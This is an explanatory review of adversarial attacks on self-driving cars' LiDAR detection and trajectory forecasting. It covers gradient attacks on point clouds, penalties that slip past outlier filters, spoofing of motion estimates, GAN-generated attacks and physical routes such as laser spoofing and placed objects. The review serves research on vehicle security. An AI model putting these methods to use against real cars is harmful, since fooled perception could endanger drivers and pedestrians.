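# Adversarial attacks on LiDAR perception and trajectory forecasting in self-driving cars

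## How does a self-driving car get from laser pulses to a forecast, and where can it be attacked?

An adversarial attack on a self-driving car is a deliberate attempt to make its software misjudge the road. Many self-driving cars measure their surroundings with LiDAR (light detection and ranging), a sensor that fires laser pulses and times their reflections. Software picks out the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in those measurements, forecasts where each will be over the next few seconds and plans a path around them. An attacker can mislead the software by shining false light signals at the sensor, leaving an object at the roadside or driving another vehicle in a misleading way. Much of the research, though, uses a program to alter recorded data instead.

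Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) presented *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* as the first security study of LiDAR perception in self-driving cars. The literature has grown quickly since. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), collected 48 studies of attacks on perception, covering cameras and radar as well as LiDAR, and counted limited real-world testing among the main gaps. Real-world testing matters because a change that fools a network on a computer must still pass through a real sensor and several more stages of software before a car brakes or swerves. The main open question about these attacks is how much of their effect remains after those steps.

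### Measuring distance with light

A laser pulse travels to a surface and back, so the distance is half the round trip:

r = ct/2

Here c is the speed of light and t is the delay between pulse and echo. An echo after 133 nanoseconds means the surface is 20 m away, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 cm. Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *3D ToF LiDAR in Mobile Robotics*, write that the echo's power falls with the square of the distance, falls further in fog or rain, and depends on how well the surface reflects. The sensor records the strength of each echo as its intensity.

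Car LiDARs usually use this principle, called time of flight. *Coherent lidar for ride-hailing autonomous vehicles* (Piggott, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers at the robotaxi company Waymo, describes an alternative, coherent LiDAR, which compares the returning light wave with a reference beam. Coherent LiDAR measures speed directly and is largely immune to interference from other LiDARs, but its cost and heavy computing needs have slowed adoption.

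A spinning LiDAR carries a vertical stack of lasers, each aimed at a different vertical angle, and sweeps them through a full circle. Each recorded echo, called a return, becomes one point with a position and an intensity, and all the points from one scan form a point cloud. The same data can also be stored as a range image, a grid with one row per beam, one column per horizontal angle, and a distance in each cell. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, released the Waymo Open Dataset, a large public collection of recorded drives, in this form. *WOMD-LiDAR* (2023) specifies 64 rows and 2,650 columns for the roof sensor's grid, so each column is 360/2,650, or about 0.1358, degrees wide. The sensor completes ten scans a second.

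The grid limits how much evidence the car has about any object. A car 1.8 m wide, directly ahead at 20 m, spans 2·arctan(0.9/20), or 5.15 degrees, which is about 38 columns. At 40 m it spans 2.58 degrees and about 19 columns, and at 75 m, where Waymo cuts off the published data, it spans only about 10 columns. The 64 beams cover 20 degrees from top to bottom, so with even spacing a car 1.5 m tall would cross about 14 of them at 20 m and 7 at 40 m. Its rear would therefore fill roughly 500 cells at 20 m and roughly 130 at 40 m. The real number of points is lower because glass and dark paint return little light. An attacker therefore has far fewer points to imitate or disturb when the target car is distant.

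One laser pulse can produce several echoes. Piggott and colleagues say this happens frequently in real streets, when a beam clips the edge of an object or passes partly through road spray or foliage. Most sensors discard the extra echoes. *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Hau, Co and colleagues, 2021) gives one echo per direction as the default, and *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) lists commercial spinning LiDARs that keep only the strongest echo by default. The Waymo dataset provides two echoes per pulse.

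Light that hits a solid surface goes no further, so the scan misses whatever is behind it. This is called occlusion, and the empty region is a LiDAR shadow. A van hides the car behind it, and the near side of any car hides its far side, so a point cloud contains only the surfaces facing the sensor. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, treat these patterns as physical laws that a genuine scan must obey.

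*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that adds simulated attacks to recorded Waymo drives, enforces occlusion for each laser beam. It deletes a false point that falls behind every real return in its direction. A false point in front of the real surface replaces the real return, which survives as a second echo only 1% of the time. These rules are correct for light that starts at the sensor, but light from an attacker's laser does not have to follow them. A sensor that keeps only the strongest echo can record a false point behind a real surface if the attacker's pulse is stronger. Hau and colleagues exploit this single-return default by injecting points behind a car, which makes the car's own points disappear. Whether a false point is realistic therefore depends on the sensor's settings as well as on geometry.

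### From points to a plan

The sensing chain is everything between the physical scene and the driving decision. The sensor's output goes to the 3D detector, a neural network that turns a point cloud into labelled boxes. Point clouds are poorly suited to neural networks because the points are sparse and unordered, whereas the pixels of an image sit on a regular grid (Kim and Kaur, 2024, *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*). Most detectors therefore sort the points into a grid.

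Cao and colleagues (2019) attacked Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. At the time, Apollo used a map to discard points away from the road, divided the area within 60 m into 512 by 512 cells, and summarised each cell in eight numbers, including the greatest height, the mean intensity and the number of points. A neural network then computed the probability that each cell belonged to an obstacle. A clustering step joined cells with a probability above 0.5 into candidate objects, dropped candidates with an average confidence below 0.1, and drew a box around each of the rest.

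Apollo's cells give a view from above. Other detectors divide space into small three-dimensional cells called voxels and learn which features of each voxel matter. PointPillars, a widely used detector that appears in many attack studies, stretches its voxels into vertical columns for speed. PointRCNN, another common target, works directly on the points without using cells. All these detectors produce boxes with a position, a size, a heading and a confidence score, and the software ignores boxes whose score is too low. An attacker can therefore hide a car from the software by lowering its score from just above the threshold to just below it.

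A tracker then links the boxes from successive scans and estimates each object's speed, acceleration and rate of turn. Small errors in position can cause large errors in speed. If the box around a parked car shifts by 20 cm between two scans a tenth of a second apart, the car's estimated speed before smoothing is 2 m/s, about the pace of a slow jog. Trackers smooth such jumps, but a steady drift over many scans looks much like real motion.

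Trajectory forecasting, also called motion prediction, starts from the tracks. Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, write the recent past as

X = (X⁻ᴴ⁺¹, …, X⁰)

where the raised figures mark time steps, not powers. X⁰ is the present, H is the number of steps in the record, and each entry holds the position, velocity, acceleration and heading of every road user in view. The forecaster computes future positions Y = (Y¹, …, Yᵀ) from X. The planner takes the present state X⁰ and the forecast Y and computes the car's own path, P.

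Two measures of forecasting error are standard. If yᵗ is the forecast position of a road user at step t and sᵗ the position it really reaches, then

ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖yᵗ − sᵗ‖ (summed over t = 1, …, T)

FDE = ‖yᵀ − sᵀ‖

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the forecast and actual positions over all time steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. Suppose a parked car stays put while the forecast has it 0.5 m away after one step, 1 m after two and 1.5 m after three. The ADE is 1 m and the FDE is 1.5 m. Both figures are the same whether the false path leads onto the pavement or into the traffic lane, but only the path into the lane calls for braking. Lou and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work and design their attack to bring the forecast Y close to the planned path P.

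Khan and colleagues point out that the whole design assumes each module can rely on the output of the one before. An error in the scan can therefore affect braking, though it does not always get that far. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers for *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on cars, ground robots and drones, and drew up rules for when an error gets through. Under these rules, an error in a single scan does not corrupt the tracker, and an error must persist in nearly every scan to corrupt the forecast. Tracking sometimes helps the attacker by carrying the error through scans in which the attack fails. Forecasting can also help. A phantom (an object that the car perceives where there is none) may be too far away to matter now, but it can trigger immediate braking if it is forecast to cross the car's path. The rules are based on expert judgement, not measurement. They also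 cover only cars with separate modules, which excludes newer systems in which one network handles everything from sensor data to driving.

### Computing an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The basic recipe comes from image recognition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from the loss J, the number that training pushes down and that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Its gradient gives the effect on J of a slight change in each input number. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step, changing every input number by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

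η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y the correct answer, θ the network's parameters and η the change that the attacker adds to x. The method works because small changes to many inputs can add up to a large error. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, an attack that changes each input by ε shifts the output by εmn. Random noise of the same size shifts it far less because the effects mostly cancel. On a dataset of handwritten digits, with ε set to a quarter of the brightness range, a simple classifier misread 99.9% of the altered images.

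Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, first define a set S of changes that the attacker may make, and then iterate

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)))

where L is again the loss, α the step size, and Π the projection, which moves the result back to the nearest permitted input whenever a step leaves the allowed region. They restarted the procedure from up to 100,000 random points around images from two small datasets. The final losses came out very close together, which is their evidence that other methods based on gradients would not find much worse inputs.

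For point clouds, the attacker shifts each point xᵢ by a small vector δᵢ. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) gives the usual objective as L = L_adv + λL_per. Minimising L_adv makes the detector fail, minimising L_per keeps the shifts small, and λ sets the balance between them. The mathematics is the same as for images, but the set S of allowed changes has to be different. An attacker can slightly change every pixel in an image file, but nobody on a street can move every point of a scan independently by two centimetres.

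Real conditions also vary. A perturbation computed for one distance and one viewing angle may fail a metre further on, and for this problem *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced expectation over transformation, or EOT. The attacker optimises the average loss over a whole range of likely conditions T:

maximise, over δ in S, the mean of L(θ, τ(x + δ), y) for conditions τ drawn from T

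For an attack on a car, τ might stand for the car's speed, its distance or a small error in where the attacker puts an object. The 2017 paper applied the method to solid 3D objects, which then fooled image classifiers in the physical world from many viewpoints. Because EOT optimises an average, an example can still fail under some transformations. *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2022) found such failures and proposed optimising against the worst transformation instead. Neither method accounts for conditions the attacker leaves out.

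A further obstacle is specific to cars. Lou and colleagues point out that the modules of a driving system contain steps that gradients cannot pass through, so an attacker cannot simply use PGD to work backwards from the plan to the laser pulse. In practice, attackers optimise an attack against one module at a time or search by trial and error.

### What the attacker knows and can reach

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can compute its gradients. Cao and colleagues (2019) assumed white-box access to Apollo, reasoning that an attacker could reverse-engineer the software. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge. The ATLAS benchmark assumes an attacker who needs only the sensor's publicly known scan pattern.

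A black-box attacker can still compute an attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real target. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial images often transfer between different networks. But when Sun and colleagues (2020) optimised 20 sets of false points that fooled Apollo 5.0, none fooled two other LiDAR detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN. Twenty is a small sample, and those attacks suited Apollo's particular cells, but the result is reason enough not to assume that a white-box attack threatens cars in general.

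Attack success rates need the same caution, because each study defines success differently and equal percentages can describe quite different events. In ATLAS, an injection succeeds if the detector outputs a box that overlaps the phantom by at least 70%, measured as shared volume over combined volume. A removal succeeds if no box overlaps the real target by that much, so a badly placed box counts as a disappearance. Lou and colleagues count how often the forecast leads to a collision with the victim's planned path.

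Attacks differ most in whether they alter the data file or the physical world. Editing the file is the easiest attack for a researcher to assume, but one of the hardest for a criminal to carry out, because it requires breaking into the car's computer. Edited scans can also contain things no LiDAR could record, such as a point between two beams or a surface hidden behind a wall. An attack is physically realizable only if real objects or signals can produce it in front of a real sensor. Attackers can do this in three ways.

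An attacker can cause errors at the sensor, the detector or the forecaster. In spoofing, the attacker sends false laser pulses to the LiDAR, which can inject points or remove real ones. The attacker can instead place an object in the scene, such as a sheet of cardboard. It reflects the car's own pulses and the sensor measures it correctly, but the detector makes a mistake. The attacker can also drive a nearby vehicle along a path chosen to make the forecast Y wrong, even though every point, box and track is accurate. Lou and colleagues consider lasers costly and conspicuous because of the equipment and timing they require, and doubt that a driver can follow a computed path precisely enough. They favour placed objects, which they use in their own attack.

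Researchers call many of these attacks stealthy, but they use the word in different senses. Cao and colleagues (2019) mean that a person at the scene notices nothing, since the laser pulses are invisible and the device is small. In the literature on computed perturbations, stealth usually means that a person viewing the data notices nothing. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that a larger perturbation size ε fools the model more often but is easier for a human to spot. Nobody inspects the point cloud on the road, so this second kind of stealth protects an attacker mainly from later investigation.

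The third sense concerns automatic checks, such as the one Sun and colleagues (2020) built to look for free space inside a detected box, where laser beams have passed straight through what should be a solid car. Invisible laser pulses can fail this check, while a clearly visible cardboard sheet should pass because its points are genuine reflections.

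## How can small geometric distortions make a network misread a point cloud?

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) sorts the possible edits to a point cloud into three kinds: shifting existing points, adding new ones and dropping some. Researchers first tried these edits on single, complete objects and later on road scenes. The early results are now mostly of historical interest, but attacks on driving data still use the same mathematics.

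### Shifting, adding and deleting points

Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, attacked PointNet, a network that computes features for each point separately and then keeps only the largest value of each feature. Their objects came from ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed shapes in 40 categories, such as chairs, bottles and airplanes. They spread 1,024 points over the surface of each shape and scaled it to fit a ball of radius 1. The attacker picks a wrong label t and looks for an altered cloud P′ that solves

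minimise f(P′) + λ · D(P, P′)

f(P′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(P′) − Zₜ(P′), 0 )

Here Zᵢ is the network's score for label i, and D measures how far P′ has moved from the original cloud P. If the network gives "bottle" a score of 7 and the attacker's label "vase" a score of 4, then f is 3. It reaches zero when "vase" scores as high as "bottle", and after that only the distance penalty matters. The weight λ again sets the balance between the two terms, and Xiang and colleagues ran a ten-step search for the value that gave the smallest successful distortion.

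"Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds" tested whether a network could be made to misclassify 250 objects as each of nine wrong categories, for a total of 2,250 cases. Shifting existing points succeeded in every case. Adding new points also succeeded every time; these started exactly on top of existing points, and an optimiser then moved them away. Adding one compact cluster of points succeeded in 78.8% of cases, and adding three succeeded in 99.3%.

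Deletion is harder to optimise because a point is either present or absent, so there is no gradient to follow. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, replaced deletion with a smooth movement towards the object's centre, where a point carries almost no information about shape. They scored each point as

sᵢ = −(∂L/∂rᵢ) · rᵢ²

where L is the network's loss and rᵢ the point's distance from the centre. A high score means that moving the point inwards would raise the loss sharply. Deleting the 200 highest-scoring of 1,024 points cut PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 44.3%, whereas deleting 200 at random left it at 87.7%. PointNet tolerates random losses because its output depends only on the points that supply the largest feature values, and the attack goes after exactly those points.

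These attacks required full knowledge of the network. When Xiang and colleagues tested their shifted point clouds on two other networks, only 3.9% caused any error in PointNet++ and 1.9% in DGCNN. Even a second PointNet, trained from different starting weights, misclassified only 5.5%.

### Two ways to measure a distortion

The penalty D decides what kind of distortion the optimiser produces. If the attacker only shifts points, D can simply add up how far each one moved. Adding or deleting points breaks that one-to-one match, so researchers use two measures that compare each point with its nearest neighbour in the other cloud. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, define the Chamfer distance between an altered cloud P′ of n′ points and an original P of n points as

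C(P′, P) = (1/n′) · Σ min ‖p′ − p‖² (summed over p′ in P′, each with its nearest p in P) + (1/n) · Σ min ‖p − p′‖² (summed over p in P, each with its nearest p′ in P′)

Their Hausdorff distance keeps only the worst case among the altered points:

H(P′, P) = max over p′ in P′ of ( min over p in P of ‖p′ − p‖² )

If an attacker shifts four points, spaced 1 m apart on a straight line, sideways by 10 cm, each squared distance is 0.01 m². The average in each direction is also 0.01, so the Chamfer distance is 0.02 and the Hausdorff distance is 0.01. If the attacker instead shifts only one point by 20 cm, its squared distance is 0.04 and the other three are zero. Both averages are still 0.04/4 = 0.01, so the Chamfer distance is unchanged, but the Hausdorff distance is four times as large. The contrast is far greater in a line of 1,024 points.

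| Edit | Chamfer distance (m²) | Hausdorff distance (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| All 4 points shift by 10 cm | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1 of 4 points shifts by 20 cm | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| All 1,024 points shift by 10 cm | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1 of 1,024 points shifts by 20 cm | 0.00008 | 0.04 |

When the Chamfer distance is the only penalty, an optimiser can therefore place a few points far from the surface with almost no increase in the penalty. Xiang and colleagues saw this in their addition attacks, where the Chamfer penalty led to fewer added points than the Hausdorff penalty (51 against 88 on average) but to more obvious outliers.

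Both measures can also be zero when the point cloud has changed. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) notes that copying existing points leaves both at zero. The one-sided Hausdorff distance above also stays at zero when points are deleted, even if they make up half a car, because the remaining points have not moved.

### Attacks that follow the surface

Outliers are easy to filter out. Statistical outlier removal, a common cleaning step, discards points that lie unusually far from their neighbours. When Wen and colleagues used it to remove 1% of the points, about ten per object, the success rate of Xiang's shifting attack fell from 100% to 1.42%.

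Their own attack adds a penalty for changes in curvature. For a point p with k nearest neighbours q, they estimate curvature as

κ(p) = (1/k) · Σ |⟨(q − p)/‖q − p‖, n⟩|

where n is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the surface and the angle brackets denote the inner product. On a flat panel every neighbour lies at right angles to n, so κ is zero. Pull one point 5 cm out of the panel while its neighbours stay 10 cm away along the surface, and its κ jumps to 0.05/√(0.05² + 0.10²), or about 0.45. The penalty is the average squared difference between the curvature at each altered point and at the nearest original point. The full distance term is the Chamfer distance, plus 0.1 times the Hausdorff distance, plus this curvature penalty.

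With the Hausdorff, curvature and Chamfer terms all included, 83.47% of the attacks on PointNet still worked after 1% of the points were removed, and 52.61% still worked after 5% were removed. At 1% removal, the share that still worked fell to 24.51% without the Hausdorff term, 53.85% without the curvature term, and 82.17% without the Chamfer term.

In *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022) let each point move only within the tangent plane, the flat plane that touches the surface there. They rotate the coordinates at each point so that the third axis is perpendicular to the surface, then set the gradient along that axis to zero. If g₁ and g₂ are the remaining gradient components, the point's sensitivity is √(g₁² + g₂²). Shifting only the most sensitive 30% of points reduced accuracy by more than 40% on several networks. On average, two networks shared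 75.8% of their most sensitive points, compared with the 30% expected by chance. An attacker can therefore use a substitute model to choose which points to move, then test small shifts on the real target.

Wen and colleagues had already recognized that sliding points along a surface changes only the sampling, so a fresh scan of the object could undo the attack. A spinning LiDAR makes such a scan ten times a second. They therefore also built a version that moves points only perpendicular to the surface, which changes the object's shape. To test it, they reconstructed a solid surface from each altered cloud and sampled new points from it. Only 19.65% of the attacks still worked on PointNet, 11.20% on PointNet++ and 8.24% on DGCNN. They then 3D-printed 15 of the successful shapes and scanned the prints, and 11 of them still fooled PointNet. If that proportion held for all the successful shapes,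 about one in seven attacks on PointNet would survive both resampling and printing. The 2019 paper *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* notes that preprocessing easily removes small point shifts, and uses large, visible changes of shape instead.

Later work added similar constraints. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) lists attacks that preserve symmetry, keep points evenly spread or move them in a combination of directions perpendicular and tangent to the surface. *Topo-ADV* (2026) still combines Chamfer distance and curvature with a smoothness term. According to *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026), geometry-aware attacks are strong against the network they were computed on but still generalise poorly to others. The objects are also very different from what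 a car's LiDAR records. A ModelNet40 chair has 1,024 points spread over all sides, while the rear of a car 40 m away yields roughly 130 at most.

Much of this literature aims at "imperceptible" changes, but researchers disagree about how easily people notice changes to a point cloud. Naderi and Bajić suggest that people may overlook them because they are less used to point clouds than to images. Wen and colleagues hold that stray points stand out because a point cloud has no texture or shading to hide them. In their online study, participants compared pairs of altered clouds and chose the geometry-aware version as closer to the original in 82.06% of 1,500 trials. Passengers in a working car don't make such comparisons, so "imperceptible" there can only mean that a change is small by some chosen measure and gets past the automatic filters. The outlier-removal results are better evidence of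 that than the human study.

### Bending the scan by falsifying the car's motion

Editing individual points means breaking into the car's software. Li, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation*, looked for another way in. A spinning LiDAR needs time to complete a turn, and the car moves meanwhile. At 30 m/s, with 20 turns a second, the car covers 1.5 m per turn, so the raw scan is distorted. The software corrects this by dividing the scan into slices, looking up the car's estimated position and heading for each slice, and moving the slices into a common frame:

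P = [T₀P₀; T₁P₁; …; Tₙ₋₁Pₙ₋₁]

Pᵢ holds the points in slice i, and Tᵢ is the shift and rotation that the correction applies to them. If the car's estimate of its own motion is wrong, Tᵢ is wrong, and the correction distorts an accurate scan. The estimate relies partly on satellite navigation, which an attacker can spoof with false radio signals.

The corrected scan depends smoothly on the motion estimate T, so Li and colleagues could run projected gradient descent on T instead of on the points. They divided each scan into 100 slices of 3.6 degrees. A car 20 m ahead spans about 5 degrees, so it falls across two or three slices, and the attack can push each slice in a different direction. They limited the false shift to 10 cm and the change in each entry of the rotation matrix to 0.01. Even a change of 0.01 can move a point 30 m away by 30 cm along each axis.

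Li and colleagues tested the attack against PointRCNN on nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. They measured average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that rewards a detector for finding real objects and penalises false boxes. Without an attack, PointRCNN scored 47.44 on the easiest cars. They also tried random errors of a similar size.

| What the error changes | AP with random errors | AP with optimised errors |
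|---|---|---|
| Individual points | 30.09 | 16.42 |
| Car's position | 17.00 | 11.72 |
| Car's heading and tilt | 12.30 | 2.35 |
| Position, heading and tilt | 5.66 | 0.19 |

The attack on the full motion estimate almost completely disabled the detector, but random errors did 88% as much damage. The comparison slightly favours the random errors, because about a third of their position shifts along any one axis exceed the attack's 10 cm limit. Even so, the result is better evidence that PointRCNN handles jagged motion correction badly than that optimising the attack adds much.

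Real motion estimates are unlikely to be that jagged. The public data has labels only twice a second, so Li and colleagues treated each scan as lasting 0.5 seconds, although the sensor takes 0.05. At the true speed, each slice lasts half a millisecond, and an error that jumps from 10 cm on one side to 10 cm on the other between slices implies a sideways speed of 400 m/s. More worryingly, AP still fell to 12.51 when they tested a smooth error that follows a cubic curve over the scan. But a smooth swing between the two limits in 0.05 seconds still implies an average false speed of 4 m/s, which the car's inertial sensors could contradict. Li and colleagues did not spoof a real receiver, so whether a car would accept such an error remains untested.

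The errors computed for PointRCNN also worked on a version of PointPillars, a different type of detector. Its mean AP over ten categories (mAP) fell from 35.4 to 14.8, and its AP for pedestrians fell from 66.9 to 18.6. These errors seem to transfer much better than those Xiang and colleagues tested, but the PointPillars test didn't include random errors for comparison, so bending the scan at random might have caused part of the same drop.

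### Recent detectors under attack

PointRCNN and PointPillars are old designs. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, asked whether newer detectors are harder to fool. They compared CenterPoint with the newer FocalFormer3D, which both sort points into voxels, and PointPillars with the newer PillarNeSt, which both use vertical columns, or pillars. On clean nuScenes data the newer models were more accurate. FocalFormer3D had an mAP of 70.5 against 58.0 for CenterPoint, and PillarNeSt had 66.9 against 35.9 for PointPillars.

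Four of the five attacks were white-box. Three of these shift, add or delete points to lower the detector's confidence, which the study gives as

confidence = √(class probability × overlap score)

where the overlap score rates how well the box fits the object. With a class probability of 0.9, confidence drops below 0.15, the study's cut-off for a successful attack, once the overlap score falls below 0.025. The fourth attack weakens the internal features that contribute most to detection and strengthens the rest. The fifth, LiDAttack, is a black-box method that searches by trial and error. The table shows the percentage of its clean AP for cars that each detector lost on nuScenes.

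| Attack | CenterPoint (voxels) | FocalFormer3D (voxels) | PillarNeSt (pillars) | PointPillars (pillars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting points | 65.5 | 38.9 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Adding points | 3.9 | 7.8 | 32.2 | 85.4 |
| Deleting points | 15.1 | 20.6 | 24.6 | 25.9 |
| Weakening key features | 16.6 | 17.5 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| LiDAttack (black-box) | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Chandorkar and colleagues found that high-capacity voxel-based detectors are more vulnerable to shifted points than pillar-based ones. The gap was especially wide on the Waymo dataset, where CenterPoint lost 91.0% of its AP for cars and FocalFormer3D lost 88.5%, compared with 18.6% for PillarNeSt and 9.4% for PointPillars. They attribute this to voxel models' reliance on fine local detail, whereas a pillar merges points at different heights, which smooths over small shifts. The same coarseness makes pillar-based models vulnerable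 to added points. The shifting attack reduced detection accuracy more for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than for cars. On nuScenes, CenterPoint lost 85.8% of its AP for these groups.

Pillars are not necessarily safer overall, since PointPillars lost most of its AP for cars when the attacker added points. The choice of attacks also shaped the pattern, because Chandorkar and colleagues deliberately included at least one attack suited to each detector. They expected shifting points to hurt voxel models and adding points to hurt pillar models. Two detectors of each type are also a small sample for a general rule about design. There is stronger evidence that higher scores on clean data did not bring reliable protection. IZMD's *ECCV 2026 Paper Acceptance* (2026), an announcement from the researchers' institute at the University of Wuppertal, describes the recent designs as about as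 vulnerable as their predecessors.

As expected, most attacks had more trouble hiding nearby objects, which have more points. But shifting points and weakening key features worked about equally well on objects within 20 m, between 20 and 35 m, and between 35 and 50 m. These results apply to an attacker who edits the point cloud file and can move 500 points as easily as 130. An attacker on the street would have to control each of those laser returns, within the limits of the sensor's beam grid.

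Under some attacks, the network still detected the object but predicted a rotated bounding box. Among correctly identified objects on nuScenes, the attacks affected heading far more than position or size. Heading errors may not lower average precision (AP), but they may lead a forecaster to predict that a parked car will pull out.

LiDAttack, the black-box method, had little effect, typically causing losses below 2.6%. Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks, but that claim is too broad to rest on one method. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a newer framework for testing LiDAR networks, cites earlier evidence that adversarial examples transfer between networks.

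## What do GANs and diffusion models add to point-cloud attacks?

Most of the attacks described so far start from an existing point cloud and search for a small change that fools a network. Attackers must repeat the search for every new object, and it often leaves stray points that a filter can remove. Generative models instead learn to produce new data resembling their training examples. Researchers first used them to speed up attacks and later to imitate shapeless things such as smoke. Some now use them to generate entire objects or scans that a network misreads.

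### Attacking in a single pass

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. "Adversarial" refers to this contest, and most GANs are not used for attacks.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *LG-GAN*, turned the idea into an attack on point-cloud classifiers. Their generator takes an object's point cloud P and a wrong label t that the attacker has picked, and outputs a distorted cloud P̂ with the same number of points. It computes features of P at four levels of detail and feeds the label into several of the layers that rebuild the coordinates. Training minimises

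L_G = L_cls + α · L_rec + β · L_dis

The first term, L_cls, falls as the target network becomes more confident in the label t. L_rec measures how far the points have moved, and α and β are weights. The last term is

L_dis = (1 − D(P̂))²

where D is the discriminator's score, which its own training pushes towards 1 for real clouds and towards 0 for generated ones. A distorted chair that scores 0.3 adds 0.49 to the loss before weighting, and one that scores 0.9 adds only 0.01. Training took about eight hours on one graphics card. After that the attacker no longer needs the discriminator, and each new object takes one pass through the generator.

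The table compares LG-GAN with the shifting attack of Xiang and colleagues, which optimises each point cloud step by step. Zhou and colleagues ran both attacks against PointNet on ModelNet40 objects. An attack counts as successful only if the network gives the label the attacker chose.

| Measure | Step-by-step optimisation | LG-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Success on PointNet | 100% | 98.3% |
| Time per object | 40.80 s | 0.040 s |
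| Chamfer distance from the original | 0.006 | 0.038 |
| Success after random deletion of points | 0% | 88.8% |
| Success after outlier removal and upsampling | 0% | 84.8% |
| Transfer to PointNet++ | 0% | 11.6% |
| Transfer to DGCNN | 0% | 14.5% |

LG-GAN is about a thousand times faster, but distorts the object about six times as much by Chamfer distance. It also did better than other quick methods. The fast gradient sign method took 0.082 seconds and reached the chosen label only 12.2% of the time, while a version that repeats the step took 0.275 seconds, succeeded 73.0% of the time and distorted the objects far more. At ten LiDAR scans a second, LG-GAN could in principle alter each scan as it arrives. This speed matters to an attacker with access to the car's computer, but not to one who plans to leave an object at the roadside and can run a slow optimiser overnight.

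The larger distortion probably explains part of LG-GAN's resistance to filtering, but the discriminator also contributed. Without the discriminator, the success rate after outlier removal and upsampling fell from 84.8% to 72.0%. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the attacks had shifted the objects off-centre. When they recentred each cloud, LG-GAN's success rate fell to about 83%, while the step-by-step attack's fell from 100% to zero. The step-by-step attack is therefore of little use against a real system, since simple recentring can undo it.

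The distortions are noticeable. When Zhou and colleagues gave more weight to misclassification, the attack succeeded more often but deformed the objects more. With only slight changes, it succeeded about 40% of the time. It still transferred poorly to unfamiliar networks, although causing one particular wrong label is harder than causing any error.

### Imitating mist and smoke

Mist and smoke scatter laser pulses, but their shape changes constantly, so an optimiser cannot set the position of each point. For *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead recorded real mist and smoke. They placed a 32-beam LiDAR 10 m from a car in a factory building and scanned the car while spraying water mist or releasing smoke nearby. The mist recordings alone contain more than 128,000 scans.

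In a physical test, a LiDAR sensor recorded 757 points from the front of the car in clear air. With mist in front of the car, it recorded between 274 and 325, so the mist hid 57% to 64% of the points. This loss alone would not necessarily make a car undetectable, because the remaining points are more than twice the roughly 130 that the Waymo roof sensor could record from the rear of a car at 40 m.

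Zheng and colleagues then trained a GAN, PCS-GAN, to generate new sequences of mist and smoke. It represents the content of the cloud separately from its motion. One discriminator evaluates single scans and another evaluates three consecutive scans, so the generated mist must look and move realistically. The output was close to the recordings, with a Chamfer distance of 0.02 for mist, compared with 1.56 for an existing simulation method.

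To test detectors, they added the generated mist to cars in nuScenes and in KITTI, an older public dataset of drives around Karlsruhe, Germany. They converted each combined scene into a range image and kept only the nearest point in each cell to reproduce occlusion. An attack counted as successful if a detector that had found the car no longer produced a box with a confidence above 0.5 and an overlap above 70%. Across 12 detectors, attacks succeeded in 83.2% to 95.3% of cases with mist and 76.0% to 93.3% with smoke.

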